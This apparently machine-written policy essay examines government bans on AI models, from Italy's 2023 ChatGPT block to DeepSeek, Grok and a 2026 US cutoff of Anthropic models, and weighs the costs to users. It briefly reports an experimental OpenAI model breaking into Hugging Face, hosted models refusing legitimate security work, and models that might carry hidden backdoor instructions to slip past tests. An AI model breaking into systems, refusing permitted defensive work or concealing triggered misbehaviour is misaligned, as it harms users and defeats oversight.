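A government that bars a model is using access to its market as leverage over the developer, the reverse of a developer threatening to leave. The government is betting that the developer would rather obey its rules than go without its customers there. This has worked when the developer could easily fix the problem, but it has mostly failed when the government objected to the developer's home country.

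### From staff phones to the whole market

The mildest measure is to bar a model from government devices, which leaves state employees free to use it at home on their own devices. In February 2025 Virginia's governor barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from devices and networks that the state government owns or runs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Texas and New York took similar steps, and that legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that also covered other Chinese models.

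A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying the model, and may also cover other companies' products that contain it. Removal from app stores is the first step that affects the general public. A network block requires internet providers to stop connecting their customers to the service. An order to leave the market is the most severe measure in law, but a network block can cut off more people if the developer ignores the order.

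The main cases outside the United States and China came out as follows:

| Case | What the authority wanted | Duration | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy notices, a right to object, age checks | Four weeks, March to April 2023 | Most of what it asked for |
| DeepSeek, Italy | An account of its data use, and compliance with EU law | From January 2025, with no settlement that year | No change in data handling |
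| DeepSeek, South Korea | Compliance with privacy law | About ten weeks, February to April 2025, new downloads only | Changes to data transfers and privacy terms |
| DeepSeek, Germany | An end to data transfers to China, or removal of the app | Notice to app stores in June 2025 | DeepSeek had refused both |
| DeepSeek, Taiwan and Australia | Nothing from DeepSeek; the bans protected government systems | From early 2025 | Not applicable |
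| Grok, Malaysia | Safeguards against sexualised deepfakes | Nearly two weeks, January 2026 | New safeguards |
| Grok, Indonesia | The same | Three weeks, January 2026 | New safeguards and a written commitment |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI could comply only by blocking Italy, although the order did not mention leaving the country.

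The Garante found that OpenAI had breached several articles of the GDPR. According to DataGuidance (2023), the regulator's objections included false statements about real people and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it would do. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported Altman's reply that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government but believed it was following the law.

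Less than two weeks into the block, the Garante published its conditions for lifting it. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to explain its data use, respect the rights of users and non-users, and settle its legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI therefore knew what would end the block, while Anthropic had no such information in the first days of the US order of June 2026.

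ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023. OpenAI had added a page explaining what personal data it trains on (described in Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI*, 2023), a form for objecting to that use, and a button for users to confirm their age. These changes required little of OpenAI. It did not have to retrain its model or prove that it could correct false statements about people, and a twelve-year-old could pass the age check by pressing the button. The Garante kept investigating and fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

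Italy also had more leverage than its size alone would give it, because the same privacy law applies across the EU and European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April. If OpenAI had refused to deal with the Garante, it might have lost access to the whole EU market.

### DeepSeek's different answers in Europe and South Korea

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, without success. It had asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company offered no changes to have it restored.

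Germany tried persuasion first. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

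Apple and Google had to review the notice but did not have to remove the app. Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* notes that regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and that a block would be new. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that notices of this kind make two companies judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. This criticism of the method is fair, but a fine is not much use against a company that has no assets in Europe and denies that European law applies to it.

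South Korea did better. In February 2025 its privacy commission got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, though existing users could still use it. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. By April it had stopped sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

The difference probably lies in what the regulators wanted. The Korean commission objected mainly to data transfers that users had not agreed to, which DeepSeek could stop. Security Affairs' *GDPR violations prompt Germany to push Google and Apple to ban DeepSeek* reports that the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that Chinese authorities have wide access to data held by Chinese companies and that Europeans have no effective legal remedy there. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law, so its only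 option was to store the data elsewhere, at some expense, for users who mostly used its app for free.

Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems within weeks of its rise to fame in January 2025, without asking the company for anything. Bans that seek no concession are best judged by whether officials stop using the app.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, the first countries to do so. The Philippines soon followed. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, saw this as a change for Southeast Asia, whose governments had usually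 waited for others to regulate technology first.

Malaysia also appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that Malaysia restored access after the platform confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February on the condition that X commit in writing to obey Indonesian law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital announced conditional restoration of access to Grok*. Both governments said they would keep checking.

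The blocks ended quickly and the governments got safeguards, but it is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations into Grok in the same weeks, and X announced restrictions on editing images of real people while the blocks were in force. The investigations probably worried X more than losing Grok users in Malaysia. The blocks did get Indonesia a separate commitment, and they protected some people while they lasted.

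### American limits on Chinese models

The strictest US measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order had existed for months before DHS published it on 20 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) says it was originally dated 24 July, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates it to 26 June.

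The order is based on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on its models. An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, it could not carry out a critical task without the product. The order does not cover national security systems, which Congress had covered in a separate law in December 2025.

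Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. It cites the collection of personal data, the storage of prompts in China and security flaws in the iPhone app. None of these applies to a copy of the model that an American contractor runs on its own machines. The department's main argument against such copies is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is a reasonable concern for a tax agency, but a much weaker argument than those against the app. As Johnson points out, the order also names no other Chinese developer, although officials have similar concerns about Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

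The federal ban on DeepSeek will be difficult to carry out in full. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agencies may not know which of their suppliers' products contain DeepSeek. Private companies and individuals can still use it.

The Trump administration has considered going much further. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported signs that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models outright. Officials had earlier discussed adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, officials had not added them in response to the distillation of American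 models.

Adding a developer to the US Entity List might not keep its models out of the country. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, yet the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both used its models. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so it doesn't stop people from downloading models the company has published.

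The Commerce Department's power over foreign information technology would be a better fit. It could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The department used this power in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. The Kaspersky comparison works well for DeepSeek's API but less well for downloaded weights, because antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker, while a downloaded model changes only when its user changes it.

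In November the administration was discussing a milder idea, requiring American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### China's approval system

China is much stricter with foreign chatbots than the United States is with Chinese ones. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must follow Chinese content law, and services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Just before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store.

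Chinese developers face heavy demands too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes extensive vetting of training data and models before release, at first mainly to protect censorship and later also to address harms such as psychological damage to users. An American company could in theory apply for approval, but it would have to build a model that avoids the subjects the Communist Party wants avoided, and the leading American developers exclude China anyway.

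China's reaction to the DeepSeek order is hard to reconcile with these rules. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" national security (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and promised to respond to any substantive harm, according to a state newspaper (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). But Americans outside government can still use DeepSeek on their phones, while people in China cannot legally sign up for ChatGPT.

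China's exclusion of foreign chatbots has largely worked if its aim was to control what chatbots tell the public and leave room for Chinese companies. Many Chinese scientists used ChatGPT anyway, but no foreign chatbot became a mass product there. The policy has not persuaded American developers to build a censored model for China.

### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

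The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model itself. It can use the API or ask for deeper access, including to source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold talks with the developer first and make any resulting commitments binding.

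A developer that ignores one of these measures, which the Act calls requests, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above €500 million in turnover, so a developer with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. As a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* stresses, a developer can be fined for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation even if its model turns out to be harmless. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

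According to The Next Web, the new powers include evaluation before release. But the Act does not make developers wait for approval, so it differs greatly from China's system. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which gives the Commission a contact that the Garante lacked when it wrote to DeepSeek.

In early August the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cyber incidents involving their models. It does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model since. One reason for caution is the risk of American retaliation. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The power to withdraw a model may have an effect even if the Commission never uses it, because it gives developers more reason to answer questions properly.

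The power to order a model's withdrawal is weakest when its weights are open. The European Commission could order Moonshot AI to withdraw Kimi K3, but European companies would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

### Which reasons justify a ban?

Governments have given five main reasons for barring a model: unlawful data handling, illegal content, espionage, political censorship in its answers, and strategic dependence. A ban addresses some of these problems much better than others.

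Unlawful data handling is a good reason to act against an app or API, but a complete block should usually not be the first step. A regulator can order changes, fine the company or, like South Korea, stop new downloads while it investigates. A block makes sense when the company refuses to answer, as DeepSeek did in Italy, or cannot protect the data in the place where it stores them. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending anything to China, so a privacy regulator has no reason to stop it. A ban on the app should therefore not cover the downloaded model.

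With illegal content, speed matters more. Each day that Grok kept undressing people in photos produced new victims, and a fine a year later could not undo the harm. Making X switch off that feature would have been a narrower measure, and blocking the whole chatbot was justified only until X did so. A ban does little about open-weight image models that people run at home, but the police can still prosecute those who make or share the pictures.

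#### Espionage and insecure code

Espionage is a strong reason to bar officials, soldiers and companies that run power grids from using Chinese-hosted AI services. A government cannot easily check what happens to prompts on a server in China, and a leak may do lasting damage. The risk is close to nil for a baker who uses DeepSeek to write menus. A ban on government use deals with most of the espionage risk and has few drawbacks.

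Running the model locally stops the flow of data, but the model may still write bad code. Just Security cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. If the usual rate were 20%, it could rise to as much as 30%. The finding does not prove that anyone planted the flaws, and a company that tests its code might catch them. But code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor, so a ban limited to government may miss some of it.

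*Test, Standardize, Restrict* therefore proposes public tests first, then standards for models of any origin, and restrictions based on the results. It estimates that a strong US testing body would cost $60 million a year. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also wants market access to depend on mandatory safety tests for every model. This is better than banning models by origin, provided that the tests can detect serious problems. A model with a hidden instruction to misbehave only in rare circumstances could pass most of them.

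A host state also cannot protect itself from hackers by banning the models they use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an attacker broke into several South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A Korean ban on DeepSeek would hardly have stopped a criminal, and it might have hurt defenders, since some closed models refuse security work. The Atlantic Council notes that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work.

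#### Censored answers

Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions even when an American company runs them. Just Security cites their denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and reports that US government testers have found more of this bias in each new Chinese model. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorts facts about the Baltic states.

A model's political views are the weakest of the five reasons for a ban. A democracy lets people read Chinese state newspapers, so it would be odd to forbid a chatbot that repeats the same views. The US Supreme Court avoided a similar question in January 2025, when it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The court relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data rather than on objections to TikTok's content.

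The state can publish test results and keep such models out of its own schools and information services. If a model's weights are open, developers can also fix it directly by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions the original had avoided.

#### Strategic dependence

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. American phone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who say China's approach combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It adds that the licence terms for Chinese models are already getting worse. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires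 larger companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

The committees are right that Beijing could hold back future versions. But by their own account, replacing a model can take months, compared with years for Huawei's equipment, and nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. A country that relies on closed American models is more exposed to a sudden cutoff, as the events of June 2026 showed.

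A ban is also an odd way to deal with dependence on a foreign model, because users immediately lose the access that the government fears a foreign state might cut off later. Two of the committees' recommendations, to build an American alternative and to find out which models companies are running, would help without causing that loss. A ban makes more sense for systems that would take years to replace, such as those built into power stations, and it works best before anyone has installed them.

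### Protectionism, censorship and ordinary law

Critics of bans suspect governments of protecting their own companies, and in the American debate they have some evidence. A ban on Chinese models would remove the cheapest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why Axios warned that it could lock in their dominance. In July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies called the idea "a tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders said they used open-weight models in their products. The founders opposing a ban have an interest in cheap models, as do their customers.

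The Atlantic Council argues that the government should punish conduct, such as fraud or theft of trade secrets, rather than restrict code. It accepts that a government may refuse to buy a product while letting others use it. By that test, the DeepSeek order is acceptable but a general ban is not. The argument is persuasive for open weights, because the developer often has no further role after publication. It is weaker for a hosted service, because a foreign company handles people's data every day and its conduct is hard to separate from the product.

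Supporters of bans reply that every country sets conditions for selling in its market. A carmaker cannot sell a car whose brakes fail the safety test, wherever the car was made, and nobody calls this censorship. If a foreign chatbot company could ignore privacy law without losing access to the market, the law would bind only local companies, which would be unfair to them.

That reply is convincing for Italy in 2023. The Garante applied a law that also binds Italian companies, Italy had no major chatbot of its own to protect, and the Garante published the conditions for ChatGPT's return. Still, the block kept millions of people from using a lawful source of information for a month, over faults that OpenAI could have fixed while the service kept running. It also had [measurable effects on businesses](#). A deadline backed by a fine would probably have been enough.

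The fact that a state is enforcing its own law does not excuse every ban, because China is also doing so when it keeps out ChatGPT. A ban should be judged by whether the law itself is acceptable, whether it treats local and foreign companies alike, and whether an independent court can overturn the decision. The DeepSeek order does fairly well on these tests as a decision about the government's own computers. It would do badly as a ban on private use, because it singles out one company for faults that other models may share, and because the government kept the order from the public for months.

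A state has the strongest case for barring the public from using a foreign model when a hosted service is causing serious harm or breaking a law that applies to everyone, and the developer will not or cannot fix the problem. The state should lift the block once the problem ends. For open-weight models, restricting use in government and critical infrastructure is easier to justify and enforce than a general ban, which would mostly affect law-abiding companies.

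## Who pays when access is cut?

The people who lose most from a cutoff often have no part in the dispute that caused it. Their losses are usually hard to measure, but Italy's ChatGPT block of April 2023 came close to an experiment because the whole country lost access with almost no warning while its neighbours kept it. Researchers could therefore compare Italians with similar people abroad.

### Programmers in Italy

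The first estimates came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and which records their public activity daily. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, came out while the block was still in force. It compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users who named an employer or other organisation in their profile, Italians became half as likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) in the first two working days of the block. Their release rate then recovered.

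The 50% figure is based on very few events. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and about 960 of the Italians had named an organisation. Halving the rate for two days therefore means roughly 23 fewer releases. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers lost time looking for ways around the block. Italian searches for VPNs, measured on an index from 0 to 100, were 52 points higher on the first working day than expected from the pattern in other EU countries, and 21 points higher on average that week. About 10% more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's address. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the data do not show whether the people searching were the ones who published less code.

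A year later the two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and instead found no significant effect on overall output. They followed more than 36,000 users for the four working days before the block and the four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became about 10% more likely to do some work there in the first two days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced users did about as much as before but resolved fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks).

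The paper suggests that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. It may also have distracted them. The joining date is a crude measure of experience, since a veteran can open a new account. The study had not appeared in a journal by August 2026, when *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cited it as a working paper.

Over a longer period, the block does seem to have reduced output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' output of code by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

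In this study beginners lost the most output, while in Kreitmeir and Raschky's they gained. Both results could be right, because the beginners' gain was already shrinking by the end of the first week, and a programmer who works better for two days without a chatbot may still produce less over a month without one. The longer study is more useful for estimating the losses from a cutoff, although a longer period also leaves more time for unrelated events in Italy to affect the results. Both studies cover only public code, so they provide little evidence about work inside companies.

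### Investors and analysts

The largest estimate of the damage comes from the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ChatGPT block, shares in Italian information and professional services companies, which the study treated as the most exposed to ChatGPT, did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Young and small Italian companies of all kinds did about 7% worse than older and larger ones.

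The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT had been helping small companies compete with large ones, so the block may have protected established companies from some of that competition.

A 9% fall is far too large to reflect only a month's lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, earning nothing for a month would reduce its value by less than 0.6%. Investors may have feared years of restrictions on AI in Italy. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but also fits an unrelated problem among Italian technology companies. The regressions also gave large companies more weight, so a few of them could have driven the result.

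The evidence on financial analysts is stronger. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so bad news about a company could not explain a difference between the two groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy were about 11% less likely to publish a profit forecast.

A later version, Bertomeu and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, appeared in the Journal of Accounting and Economics in August 2025. Its abstract focuses on analysts and no longer mentions the 9% fall in share prices. It reports that forecasts became less accurate, with stronger effects among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI help. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which raises costs for anyone who trades them, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

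### Why a cutoff could cost more now

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it. Most people used it by typing a question and copying the answer, and could go back to doing the work by hand. Programmers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology.

Programmers have since come to rely on AI much more. A study in *Science* found that AI helped write nearly 30% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, according to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026). Beginners used it most, but experienced programmers got almost all of the productivity gains. A cutoff now would therefore do more harm to experienced programmers, whose work is the hardest to replace.

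Models can also do longer tasks without help than before. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it in 18 months. Losing access to such a model can mean losing hours of work at a time.

But the substitutes have improved too, so a model's advantage over the next best one may have grown much less than AI's total usefulness. Estimates from Italy's month without ChatGPT are therefore more likely to understate the harm of losing all American models at once than the harm of losing a single model.

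### Customers in June 2026

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline only three days after its public release, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). That was a real disruption, but the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and most of these customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would do much more damage.

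The customers who had adopted the models fastest lost the most. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the order, had already built its product on Fable 5. Governments with access to Mythos were in a similar position. Canada had received access only that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026).

Americans also lost access, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, joked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had written his newsletter without Fable 5's help, "not that I had any choice in the matter".

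Within the United States, the order itself cut off only foreign nationals working there. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that they included Anthropic's own foreign employees. An engineer could lose the right to use a model she had helped build, while her American colleagues kept it. Because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, this difference mattered less to customers' staff than the order implied. It would matter more if a ban lasted long enough for companies to apply it person by person, because employers would then have a reason to avoid hiring foreigners for work that needs the best models.

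### Did defenders lose most?

The security experts' open letter against the order had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it, and the signatories included staff of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom (Fortune, 2026). The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it (The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

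The experts argued that the ban hurt defenders but did little to stop attackers, because other leading models had the same weakness that Amazon had found in Fable 5. But if other models are about as good, defenders can use them too and lose little. Both arguments can hold only if Anthropic's models were ordinary at the task in Amazon's report and unusually good at the harder work that defenders need.

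There is some evidence for that. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, calls the shutdown reckless. But he also cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better, and the results do not show a large gap.

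The short ban probably did little damage to software security, because fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed only 97 of them. Krikorian himself says that too few people can sort through the reports and write fixes. A project with a long list of known flaws could keep working through it without Mythos during the 18-day ban. Teams that used the model to write fixes would have lost more, and a ban of several months could have let attackers find new flaws first.

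The experts also worried about what developers would do next. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". This concern had some basis. Fable 5's new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, so the dispute continued to disrupt some programmers' work after the government lifted the ban.

### Anthropic's losses

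It is unclear how much money Anthropic lost. The company could keep selling its older models, so its lost sales were probably small compared with the cost of the settlement, which included the new classifier and joint research with the government.

The greater danger was that customers and investors would stop trusting Anthropic to keep its models available. But its planned initial public offering went ahead in November and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering might have raised more without the June order, but the order did not deter most investors.

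Other developers lost no models that month, but they had good reason to plan for delays. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model has some narrow jailbreak, although the company had an interest in saying so.

### Did customers switch, and did China gain?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers left Anthropic because of the shutdown. Customers had plenty of alternatives. Krikorian notes that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, and that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, followed within days with the open-weight GLM-5.2. But these releases are not evidence that anyone chose the models because of the order.

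The later evidence is also weak. Many of the founders in the Y Combinator survey used open-weight models, but low prices are enough to explain that. Nolan reports that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion while European politicians were calling for local alternatives. Investors do not normally arrange a deal of that size in four days, so the talks had probably begun before the shutdown. Convincing evidence would have to show what Anthropic's customers used before 12 June, during the ban and several months after it.

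The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argues in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* that ad hoc controls could help China. This is plausible because a foreign company that cannot predict which American model the US government will restrict next has a reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download and keep. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

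But a customer who lost Fable 5 could also turn to OpenAI or Google, so the first companies to benefit were probably American. China would gain more if Washington restricted several developers at once or did so repeatedly. Even then, the benefit would go mainly to Chinese open-weight models, since Beijing could cut off access to closed ones too.

The United States could also lose influence. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. So far there is better evidence for the short-term gain, since the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica during the ban. European leaders promised to spend more on their own AI, but the European Commission had announced its main package for technological independence on 3 June, before the order, so the package's cost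 cannot be attributed to the shutdown.

### Whose losses does a government count?

In the bargaining model, a government compares the value of its policy with its country's loss from a cutoff, C. In practice it cares more about some people's losses than others'. A more realistic version gives each group's loss L a weight w between 0 and 1:

C = (w₁ × L₁) + (w₂ × L₂) + …

The invented cutoff costs a country €1.5 billion. Suppose €0.3 billion of this falls on banks, whose losses the government counts in full, and €1.2 billion falls on small firms and individual users, whose losses it counts at a fifth. The government then treats the total loss as 0.3 + (0.2 × 1.2), or €0.54 billion. If its policy is worth €1 billion to it, it would never give way. If it counted everyone's losses equally, it would give way when the probability of the cutoff was above 67%.

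This is roughly what happened with news. Small publishers in Spain and local outlets in Canada suffered most, and neither government changed its law quickly to help them. The Italian studies suggest that an AI cutoff could also hurt small and young companies more than established ones. A developer that wants to put pressure on a government would do better to withhold access from banks or ministries than from the public, but those customers are also the most likely to have a contract and a second supplier.

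When a home state orders a cutoff, most of the people who lose access cannot vote there, so they have almost no influence over the decision. The June 2026 shutdown happened to hit Americans too, who could turn to members of Congress, the courts and a large industry for help. British hospitals could turn only to their own government, whose lobbying failed. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, the US government will be able to cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, and will probably feel less pressure to restore access.

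In Italy, the people who lost access lived under the state that had imposed the block. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that young people and start-ups were losing a tool they needed for work, but he could not simply end the block because the Garante is an independent regulator. The quickest way to restore access was for OpenAI to change its practices, and its customers had no power to make it do so.

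In three of the five cases below, the people who bore the losses could vote for those who made the disputed rule. Even in those cases, the losses did not lead to a quick change.

| Case | Who decided on the cutoff | Who paid most | Who could change the disputed policy | Influence of those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Early customers, security teams and Anthropic | Anthropic, over its safeguards; the department, over the ban | Some for Americans, almost none for foreigners |
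| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The Garante | Italian users, probably small firms above all | OpenAI | Weak, as customers |
| Google News in Spain, 2014 | Google | Small publishers | Spain's parliament | They could vote and lobby, but large publishers had more influence |
| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, 2023 | Meta | Local news outlets | Canada's parliament | They could vote and lobby, but few Canadians noticed the block |
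| Siri AI in the EU, 2026 | Apple | European iPhone owners | The EU's lawmakers and the Commission | They could vote, but had little reason to protest while other assistants were available |

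## How can governments protect themselves against a cutoff?

When the US government cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments could do little except ask for an exemption. Before a cutoff, governments can try to make one less likely or arrange substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, keeping open-weight models as a fallback, pooling resources with other countries, training skilled people, and fixing basic security flaws. They advise most countries against trying to match the leading developers.

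The main defences compare roughly as follows, with costs based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates:

| Defence | Cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and access agreements | Mostly legal and diplomatic work | A developer's own change of plan | The home state can override them |
| Licensed closed models in a domestic data centre | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus the licence | Loss of servers abroad | The home state can refuse to let a copy out |
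| Open-weight models in a domestic data centre | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of closed models | The copy ages, and the next version may not come |
| Pooled regional development | Several billion dollars for each large computing cluster | Dependence on foreign developers and clouds | Slow, and still reliant on imported chips |
| National development of frontier models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | In principle, any withdrawal of foreign models | Out of reach for nearly every country |

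Basic security is the cheapest layer of protection. Most attacks carried out with AI so far have exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital that has fixed these is less vulnerable if its security team loses access to its best model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that, for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

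### Guaranteed access
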